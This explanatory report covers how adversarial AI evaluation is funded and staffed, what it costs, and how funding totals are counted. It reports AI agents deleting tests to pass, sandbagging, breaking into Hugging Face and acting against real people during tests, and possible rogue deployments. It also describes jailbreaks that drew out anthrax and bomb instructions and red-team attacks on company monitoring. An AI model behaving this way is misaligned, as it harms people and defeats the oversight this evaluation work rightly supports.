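# Funding and Organisations in Adversarial AI Evaluation Research

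## What adversarial evaluation is and who carries it out

Adversarial AI evaluation tests AI models by trying to elicit their worst behaviour. Testers ask a model for instructions for making weapons, attack the filters that should block such requests, or give it a long computer task and watch for actions nobody asked for. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build the models do some of the testing. Government institutes, charities, universities and security firms do the rest, and their funding comes from quite different kinds of sources.

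An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what others can prevent it from doing. Many evaluations, such as a set of maths problems with an answer key, involve no adversary. Red-teaming, a term from military exercises, is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams in AI often search for inputs that trigger undesirable behaviour (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial evaluation includes red-teaming and any other evaluation that actively tries to bring out a model's most dangerous capability or behaviour. The boundary is unclear. A hacking test counts if the testers try to find the most the model can do, but arguably doesn't if they run it once on default settings and record the score.

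Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools, attempts and computing to get a model's best performance on a test. A model that fails a hacking task from a bare prompt may succeed on the fortieth try, with a debugger and better instructions. The same model can therefore get different scores depending on how it is tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that a score also depends on the scoring rule, the threat model (which attacker and which harm the testers have in mind) and how testers sample the model's answers.

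This matters most when a test finds nothing. Suppose a procedure draws the dangerous behaviour out of a model that has the capability on a share q₁ of attempts, and registers a hit on a share q₀ of attempts with a model that lacks it (a scorer might count a plausible but useless recipe). After n independent attempts without a hit, the odds that the model lacks the capability go up by a factor of ((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))ⁿ. Take q₀ as zero and n as 50. Elicitation good enough for a q₁ of 5% makes the clean result worth a factor of 13. Lazy elicitation, with a q₁ of 1%, makes it worth about 1.7. If the two rates are equal the factor is 1, and the testers have learned nothing however hard they pushed. (Real attempts on one model are rarely independent, so the true factor is usually smaller.)

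To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, meaning a reference model known to have the capability. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, almost no evaluations report the detection rate on such a control. Even a reported rate overstates how well the test detects the capability if the real target behaves differently once it infers that it is being evaluated.

### Four questions about one model

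A hypothetical company has a new model, Heron, that writes software and can operate a computer for hours on its own. The company wants to release it next month.

To test whether Heron can do harm without its safeguards getting in the way, testers ask for a version that refuses nothing, often called "helpful-only". They might have it attack a mock company network and see how far it gets. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a test like this, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. The 20 hours serve as a human baseline, which is how long people take, or how well they do, on the task given to the model. Testers don't want to try out a recipe for a biological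 weapon, so they may instead run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have, say, only the internet.

Testing whether anyone can defeat Heron's safeguards is a separate task, and it requires the version that customers will get. While The New York Times watched, four UK AISI staff asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Because the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, learning only that a safeguard can be broken is not very informative. The time and skill required are probably the better measure. A broken safeguard does damage only if the model can provide dangerous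 information, so testers also need to assess its capabilities.

Heron may also misbehave without an attacker. Testers give it an ordinary job, such as fixing a program until it passes all its checks, and look at whether it deletes the checks instead or enters systems outside the job. They have to read the whole record of its actions. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the example of a flight booking that can be correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way. Such behaviour may be rare, and a model that recognises a test may hide it. The model may also deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, which the field calls sandbagging.

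Finally, the company will publish an argument that Heron is safe to release, perhaps because an internal monitoring system would catch it doing anything alarming. Evaluators can test that argument and the monitoring system rather than the model. In early 2026, a staff member at METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR also writes outside reviews of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes.

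The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. Heron could be able to break into the network, hold off a red team for weeks, and still delete the checks when it gets stuck. A funder who paid for a thorough study of its hacking skill would learn nothing from it about how the model tends to behave. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) already listed misuse capabilities, safeguards and loss of control as separate testing priorities. Its other priority, broader effects on society, is mostly not an adversarial subject. The list did not include checking a developer's own safety argument.

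### Who does the testing

Heron's developer will test the model first. Its staff know the model best and can try every version, but outsiders have to take the results on trust. In 2023 the UK government wrote that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the big AI companies and that neither governments nor anyone else could verify them.

The developer may then hire a contractor, typically a firm with some skill the developer lacks. The contractor is a third-party evaluator, a term that covers testers from outside the developer's organisation, whoever pays them. But the developer is its client and normally decides what the job includes. An organisation with its own funding, such as METR, can choose its own questions and doesn't risk losing a client's fees. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it does use free model credits from them, a form of in-kind support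 (help given as access, computing or staff time instead of cash).

Government testers are publicly funded. Only governments can run some national security tests, because these require secret knowledge, for instance about weapons. But government testers have limited formal power. UK AISI is not a regulator, and no federal office or AI firm has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, its American counterpart, as Transformer observed in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

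| Type of organisation | Examples | Main kind of income |
|---|---|---|
| Company teams | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team; safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The developer's own budget, from sales and investors |
| Government institutes | UK AISI; CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026) | Public money |
| Nonprofits | METR; FAR.AI; Redwood Research; SecureBio | Donations and grants |
| Universities | Research groups at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley | Research grants and university funds |
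| Commercial firms | Irregular; Gray Swan; Apollo Research | Customers' fees and investors' money |

SecureBio works on biological risks, and FAR.AI works on the robustness of models and their safeguards. Irregular specialises in cyber attacks, and Gray Swan in breaking and building safeguards.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. Older lists tend to misclassify it because it used to operate under a nonprofit fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that holds a project's money and legal status for it. On 20 January 2026, it announced its move to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). It reasoned that demand for its work was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. It now has investors and a product arm, which began with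 tools for monitoring AI coding agents, so it belongs in the "Commercial" row, although philanthropy still supports its governance work and part of its research.

The rows overlap in other places too. UK AISI is one of METR's donors, and METR earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

### How the organisations got their names

Several of these organisations have changed their names, some more than once, so the names on a grant list from 2023 can be unfamiliar today.

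METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and on 4 December it took the name METR as a separate nonprofit.

The British institute started in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, a small unit meant to be the first team inside a G7 government able to assess frontier models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, as Markson recounts in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. On 2 November, during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it became a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute and kept its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told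 a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the advocacy group ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre continued testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

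By 12 October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change presumably follows from Executive Order 14434, which directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The Vanguard USA explained in *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff now answered informally to a White House office.

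### Why money is only part of it

A tester needs skilled staff, computing and the developer's permission. Money helps with staff, up to a point. The New York Times found that UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and that many of its people gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. An institute that depends on such people relies on their sense of duty as well as its budget. Computing is easier to buy, and developers often provide some of it free as usage credits.

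The developer of an unreleased model decides who can test it, for how long and on which version. Outside testers often receive only black-box access, which lets them send questions and read answers. White-box access would also let them examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI got no longer than that despite being a government institute with a large budget by the standards of the field. When Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, it gave access to only one government body outside the United States, UK AISI.

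Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. Testers could leak trade secrets or methods for defeating safeguards, and they need support from company staff. Charnock and colleagues think that measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison officer, can likely address both problems.

Testers don't need the developer's permission in two situations. The first is when a model is on sale, because anyone with an account can attack it. Academics in Italy recently got bomb-making instructions out of one such model by phrasing their requests as poetry. But by then the model is already in use, its filters can hide what it is capable of, and limits on the number of requests may leave the sample too small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions problems that affect even authorised testers, such as providers switching to a weaker version without notice when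 their servers are busy, and updates that invalidate results halfway through a test. The second situation is when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it and examine how it works. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. Testing of these models is limited mainly by staff and computing power, so extra money should lead fairly directly to more testing, though it may not for the leading American companies' unreleased models.

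Outside evaluators could become more dependent on developers' permission. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that outside testing has to start much earlier than the finished model. It cited that summer's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting company during a test of their hacking skills. The problem arose early in development, so a check of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would be an obvious candidate for the work, but its point about timing seems right. Embedded evaluators would see far more than visitors with a week's access, but they would need the company's continuing consent.

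## Working out what an evaluation costs

Someone who wants to test Heron needs a budget before the company hands over the model. Most of the money usually goes to paying people to write the tasks, attempt them for comparison, run the tests and read through what the model did. Published figures tend to cover only computing, which is easy to total, so they can make evaluation look much cheaper than it is.

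### What the money pays for

Evaluators start by designing tasks. A useful task is hard enough for a frontier model, has a result that testers can check, and offers no shortcut to a passing score. Borrowing existing tasks is cheaper but still takes work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for running AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) on existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Before it existed, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week.

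Tasks also stop being useful over time. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 unsolved maths problems. Its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and models had solved 17 of them by 29 October. Later models may learn those solutions in training, so testers will have to drop the affected problems when scoring those models. Tasks can also become too easy as models improve, and METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) mentions building longer ones for that reason.

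Expert staff run the project, do the elicitation and write the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. UK AISI's pay ceiling of £145,000 comes to about £12,000 a month, before pensions, taxes and office costs. Human baselines need skilled people from outside the project, usually paid by the hour. Some will give up or misread the instructions, but the evaluator still has to pay them.

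Developers charge for model usage by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. They count both what the model reads and what it writes, and an agent on a long task can use tens of millions of tokens. Kapoor and colleagues list September 2025 prices of $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. UK AISI reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) that, for hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, each attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Free usage, which METR gets from several companies, doesn't appear as an expense in an evaluator's accounts, but a funder should still estimate its price in case the credits stop.

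Testers repeat each task, which multiplies both the usage and the grading. Grading can be nearly free or very laborious. Epoch's benchmark requires proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. First Proof, another project that sets research maths for AI systems, relies on people. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom note that First Proof's thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and would have to repeat the work for a new system.

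Automatically graded evaluations still need someone to check the transcripts, the full records of what a model did. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. They also found that test data had leaked into one of their own agents, and had to throw out results that had cost them a significant amount.

Security costs more when the model is confidential or the test is dangerous. UK AISI says large-scale testing needs, among other things, somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to developers, and computers to host models. Even a well-funded evaluator can have an accident. On 28 July 2026, during a routine hacking test, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched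 off had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had to investigate, write a technical report and change its security.

Reporting is the last cost. Someone has to write up the results, agree with the developer on what is confidential, and answer questions from people who will act on the findings.

### A formula and a worked budget

These lines add up as follows:

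C = T·d + T·h·w·b/(1 − f) + M·T·r·(c + g) + S + K + R

The values below are all assumptions. They describe a fairly modest test of one model on 20 tasks that would each take a skilled person 16 hours.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Total cost | (result) |
| T | Number of tasks | 20 |
| d | Cost of designing one task | $5,000 |
| h | Hours per human attempt | 16 |
| w | Hourly rate for baselines | $100 |
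| b | Usable baselines wanted per task | 3 |
| f | Share of baselines that fail | 40% |
| M | Number of models | 1 |
| r | Model attempts per task | 10 |
| c | Model usage per attempt | $50 |
| g | Grading and checking one transcript | $100 |
| S | Core staff, four person-months | $80,000 |
| K | Security and arranging access | $30,000 |
| R | Reporting | $20,000 |

Dividing by 1 − f accounts for the failures. If 40% of people fail, an evaluator who wants three usable baselines must pay for five attempts on average. (This assumes that failed attempts take the full 16 hours. Some people will give up sooner.)

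| Cost line | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Task design | 20 × $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Human baselines | 20 × 16 × $100 × 5 | $160,000 |
| Model usage, with repeats | 20 × 10 × $50 | $10,000 |
| Grading and checking | 20 × 10 × $100 | $20,000 |
| Core staff | | $80,000 |
| Security and access | | $30,000 |
| Reporting | | $20,000 |
| Total | | $420,000 |

Human baselines are the largest expense, and model usage is about 2% of the total. If 70% of baselines fail instead of 40%, which seems plausible for two days of difficult work, the evaluator needs ten attempts per task. The baselines then cost $320,000, and the total rises to $580,000. Doubling the price of model usage would add only $10,000.

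However, an evaluator pays for the baselines only once, and pays for model usage each time it tests a new model. On the original assumptions, a second model adds only $30,000 if the same staff have time to test it. Testing six models would cost $570,000, or $95,000 each. A funder comparing two evaluators should therefore ask whether either already has tasks and baselines.

Usage can also cost more than the baselines. In this budget the baselines cost $8,000 per task, so with one model and ten attempts per task, usage costs more if each attempt costs over $800. Some attempts on frontier models have already cost more than $800.

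Asking experts how long a task would take is far cheaper than paying for baselines, but people are often bad at guessing how long work takes. UK AISI's figure of 20 hours for its network attack is an estimate. Paid baselines can be wrong too. If an evaluator throws out the failed attempts, the task will probably look shorter than it is, because slow people are more likely to give up.

### What published model runs have cost

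Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on computing to make 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. That is less than $2 an attempt. They ran each combination of model and scaffold once, and the $40,000 excludes the wages of a large research team.

Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed a later version of the same data, with 242 runs that cost about $46,000. On one 50-task software benchmark, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1, a factor of 400. Running a typical agent on seven of the benchmarks cost about $800 in total, but a single run of one of them, GAIA, could cost as much as $2,829. A budget for Heron based on what the last model cost could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

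Longer tasks raise the cost further. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running SWE-bench Multimodal, a benchmark of software problems with images, once at more than $1,000 for two of three models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. Testers may also have counted costs differently. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which recalculates costs from 58,197 records on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, warns that inconsistent accounting distorts comparisons between agents. Testers often differ on whether they include the discount that developers give when a model rereads the same text.

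Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives more detail about spending on the newest models than most published cases, although the maths benchmark it describes isn't an adversarial evaluation. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, so a full run should cost at most $20,400. Of the five models Epoch tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, for $218 and $247.

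Even this careful budget went wrong, because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices and Epoch's software used the rates for an older model. The real rates turned out to be about twice as high. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose in a footnote that attempts which hit the $300 limit had really cost between $545 and $572. They struck out a third solution because it had cost $405. At the real rates, the Astra run works out to at least $36,000. Epoch's figure of roughly $20,000 looks more like the planned limit than the actual cost.

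Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and ended up with five solved problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 in computing. Individual solutions cost between $47 and $1,384, but most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts on 56 problems that Astra never solved. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, which is $300 divided by the 3% success rate. Across all the attempts, the cost was about $44,000 per solved problem. An evaluator looking for rare successes when testing dangerous capabilities also spends most of the money on failed attempts.

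### Studies with human participants

Some evaluations need human participants. Frontier models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but that doesn't show that a novice with a model could do the work at a bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 participants. The researchers registered their design in advance, fixed the statistical analysis before learning who was in which group, and had independent adjudicators judge the results. They describe it as the largest public trial of its kind.

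This takes people, a laboratory and months of work. Assuming each participant spent 100 hours at $30 an hour, their pay would come to $459,000, more than the whole budget above. That excludes the cost of supervisors, materials and safety.

Cutting the number of participants is risky because small trials miss real effects. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is n ≈ 16·p(1 − p)/δ², where n is the number of people needed in each group, p is the average success rate and δ is the smallest difference that the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting. If about half of the people succeed, a trial of 153, with about 76 in each group, is large enough only for a difference of about 23 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take 400 in each group. The trial of 153 would probably miss an increase in novices' success from 45% to 55%, which would worry many people if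 a model caused it.

Developers also release newer models while researchers are still working. This happened to Hong and colleagues, who tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026. More money can start a trial sooner, but it won't do much to shorten the weeks that participants spend in the laboratory.

### Why a cheap test can understate risk

Testers have to stop a model eventually, usually after a set number of tokens. In July 2026 UK AISI published a briefing, *More compute, more capability*, on how much that limit affects the result. Its staff ran models with limits far above the usual ones and recorded when each success came, to see what a lower limit would have missed.

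In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks. The models attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five times without it. They could submit new answers up to 999 times, and software summarised their earlier work whenever their memory filled up. The researchers added UK AISI's results on 71 shorter hacking tasks, which ten models had attempted with up to 50 million tokens each, and on the 32-step network attack, which five models had attempted with up to 100 million.

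| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced maths | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

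The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains for software were small partly because the limits were already generous. Extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit.

Models can complete more hacking tasks when they are allowed more tokens. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks only after 10 million tokens. The institute also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Suppose Heron performs like these models, and its developer has promised to hold it back if it can do a full working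 day of expert hacking. The developer would release Heron if it ran only the cheaper test, with the 2.5 million limit, even though the 50 million limit would show that Heron should be held back.

The error makes models look less capable than they are, because longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first. No model finished the 20-hour network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also make better use of a large allowance, so a low limit hides some of the progress between generations. With a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the past year's growth in hacking horizons looks about 60% steeper.

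A higher limit needn't be expensive. At the average of $10 an attempt, giving one model five tries at all 71 hacking tasks costs $3,550. An attacker could afford that too, so successes at the higher limit are hard to dismiss as unrealistic. The models in the hacking runs did learn when they had succeeded, but a real intruder usually knows that too. A low limit is still useful for estimating what someone with little money could do, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the most the model can do.

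### When more spending stops being informative

More tokens stop helping when a model's success rate levels off. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the success rate y at the limit B with the rate at half of it:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They call the remaining growth weak if g is below one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. This is a demanding standard, because with 71 tasks and five attempts each, two successes out of 355 attempts in the second half of the allowance are enough for the curve to count as still rising. That may be right for dangerous capabilities, where a couple of late successes could be the most important finding. All ten models were still improving on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, while on HealthBench every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

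A flat curve can also result from a flaw in the test. The scaffold may have managed the model's memory poorly, or a time limit may have ended attempts early. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and regard their results as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve.

Irregular, which worked with UK AISI on the hacking tests, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the token allowance is small, because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again once extra tokens go mainly to hopeless attempts. UK AISI recommends looking for the low point in between. The low point is a sensible estimate of what hacking would cost an attacker, but it could be a poor place to stop a safety test, because the hardest tasks may need far more tokens than the average success, and an attacker who wants one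 particular system will pay for them. In UK AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the allowance, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

Cutting repeats is a safer way to save. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces free software that stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts without affecting the scores. *Knowing When to Stop* reports these savings for an evaluation with 200 questions and ten repeats, which would leave between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 attempts. A hacking test with five long attempts per task has fewer repeats to cut.

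Measuring rare successes takes many attempts. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 attempts, which cost $3,000 at $10 each but $90,000 at Epoch's limit of $300 per attempt. UK AISI's software therefore prompts users for more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

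Using fewer tasks is riskier. Ndzomga found that testers could drop 44% to 70% of tasks by keeping only those that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved. The agents stayed in nearly the same order, but predictions of their scores got much worse. That is fine for a leaderboard, but a safety tester needs to know what Heron can do, whatever its rank. A new danger would also show up first in the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, which this method drops.

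### What it takes to assess a whole company

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was a much larger job than testing one model on one set of tasks. It assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

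Before it could test anything, METR had to arrange access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used agents and how those agents were monitored. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped structure the project and negotiate the agreements. METR also wrote a private report for each company, so it had to produce five documents, each requiring separate decisions about what was confidential.

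To assess what the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's systems. To judge whether agents would attempt harm, it collected incidents from public documents and the companies' private reports, and looked for cheating in its own tests. METR's *Progress Report March–June 2026* also describes experiments on how misleading a model's written reasoning can be. As part of the same project, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. Almost all of this work is skilled labour, which cheaper computing would do little to reduce.

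METR's fundraising gives a rough idea of the scale. In late 2025 it wrote that its three main lines of work (risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring) could each make good use of about $5 million in 2026, though it may have spent more or less. The report drew on all three lines, which also had other work to do, so its cost is hard to separate out. METR wants to repeat such assessments periodically because companies keep building new models and using them internally long before release. A funder should therefore treat this work as a running cost.

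## Counting the money that reaches evaluation research

Funders need to know how much others already spend on evaluations, but nobody seems to publish that total. The closest source is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform where donors publicly fund AI safety projects. The 1 November 2026 version lists 13 funders, almost all philanthropic, with what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. These amounts add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026.

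Both sums are for AI safety, which includes training courses, policy advocacy and research on how models work internally, as well as evaluation. Manifund warns that some money may appear in two rows and that many of the figures are best guesses. Calculating a figure for evaluation from these columns requires deciding what counts, finding out how much of the money recipients actually have, removing duplicates and sorting the individual grants.

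### Deciding what to count

An estimate should state which activity, period and kinds of funder it covers. For example, it could count only the cash that testers outside the AI companies received in 2025 for adversarial evaluation of frontier models. This would exclude companies' own red teams, free computing, and grants announced in 2025 but paid in 2026. Other limits may suit other purposes, but they should be the same for every funder.

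Published figures make it difficult to count the money that reaches evaluation research. Manifund tries to count only AI safety funding, but more than half of its 2026 total is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. That money is for catastrophic risks, a category that can also include pandemics. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give as much as $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare.

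The list of funders has gaps too. The GTR AI Safety Fund, run by a German foundation, has no figure for 2025, although the foundation has had grantees since 2023. The amount is unknown, but adding up the column treats it as zero. The table also omits public budgets and Founders Pledge, which advises donors and makes grants. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen government testing and independent evaluation.

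Manifund's *Trace* (2026), a database of individual grants, is a better place to look for missing funders. It covered $2.8 billion in grants from more than 700 funders when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. These totals span about two decades. An AI assigned most of the labels describing what each grant supports, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong.

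The database also includes guesses for funders that don't report their donations, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pays for urgent projects. Trace itemises only 9% of the fund's estimated giving, so nobody can classify the other 91%. Trace's estimate for the fund in 2026 is $25 million, while the bulletin's figure, based on private communications, is $40 million.

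### Planned, committed and paid money

A funder may announce how much it plans to give, then commit money to particular recipients, and pay them months or years later. Anyone who mixes these stages can badly overstate how much money evaluators have.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to invest more than $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. By late September 2026 it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. The foundation hasn't published a list of its AI safety grants. The $250 million in its 2026 row is an estimate.

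The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* separates the stages of funding more clearly than most such announcements. The fund recommended that its donor, Jaan Tallinn, give $34.33 million. By the day of the announcement, recipients had received $6.15 million of this, less than a fifth, through faster preliminary grants. Another $18.47 million was awaiting payment. The remaining $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if recipients raised money from other donors.

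The bulletin's 2026 column mixes several kinds of figure:

| Basis of the 2026 figure | Funders | Amount | Share of column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, target or upper limit | Coefficient Giving; Longview Philanthropy; Macroscopic; Astralis Foundation | $1,400 million | 76% |
| Estimate or private information | OpenAI Foundation; AISTOF; Schmidt Sciences; GTR AI Safety Fund; Transformative AI Fund | $324 million | 17% |
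| Recommendations or expected result of a grant round | Survival and Flourishing Fund; Lightcone Commons | $109 million | 6% |
| Donations so far, extended to a full year | BlueDot Impact; Manifund | $19 million | 1% |

The 2025 column is mostly grants that funders had already made or recommended, so the apparent tripling between the two years is based on comparing past awards with future plans. Giving has probably risen a lot, but the two columns don't show by how much.

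Known grants account for about half of the $1 billion that Coefficient planned for 2026. By the start of November, its public lists showed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that the bulletin uses. Manifund found three grants outside those lists, of $160 million, more than $70 million and $10 million. These bring the total to about $527 million. Coefficient may well have made other grants without publishing them.

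Even figures for past years can change. Coefficient's public 2025 figure for one of the two funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. Anyone compiling an estimate should therefore give the date they downloaded the data.

### Multi-year awards, duplicates and free computing

Grants often cover several years. If nobody has published a payment schedule, the simplest assumption is an even spread:

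Aᵧ = A × mᵧ / m

Here A is the whole award, m is its length in months, and mᵧ is the number of those months that fall in year y. A three-year grant of $3.6 million that starts on 1 October 2025 contributes $300,000 to 2025, $1.2 million to each of the next two years and $900,000 to 2028. Counting the whole grant in 2025 would record twelve times the correct amount for that year and nothing for the next three.

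Some commitments are too vague to convert into a single annual figure. GTR's founder promised €50 million over three to seven years, or between about €7 million and €17 million a year. Manifund records this as roughly $10 million. A range would show the uncertainty better, but would be harder to add to other figures.

Money can be counted twice when one listed funder gives to another. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot now makes grants too and has its own row, so some of the same dollars may appear twice. AISTOF also makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the overall picture much, which is reasonable for a total of $1.85 billion, but evaluation is a much smaller category and a single duplicate could distort its total.

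FAR.AI, for instance, makes grants to outside researchers as well as doing its own work. Its *Grant Program* draws on $12 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so adding FAR.AI's grants to that $12 million counts the same money twice. Counting the grants to the final recipients is usually better, because their purpose is clearer. For example, a count of evaluation funding should include the grant for automated red-teaming at the University of California, Santa Barbara, but not the one for explaining the decisions of superhuman AI in games such as chess and Go. If the final grants aren't public, the count should include the $12 million and leave out whatever FAR.AI passes on.

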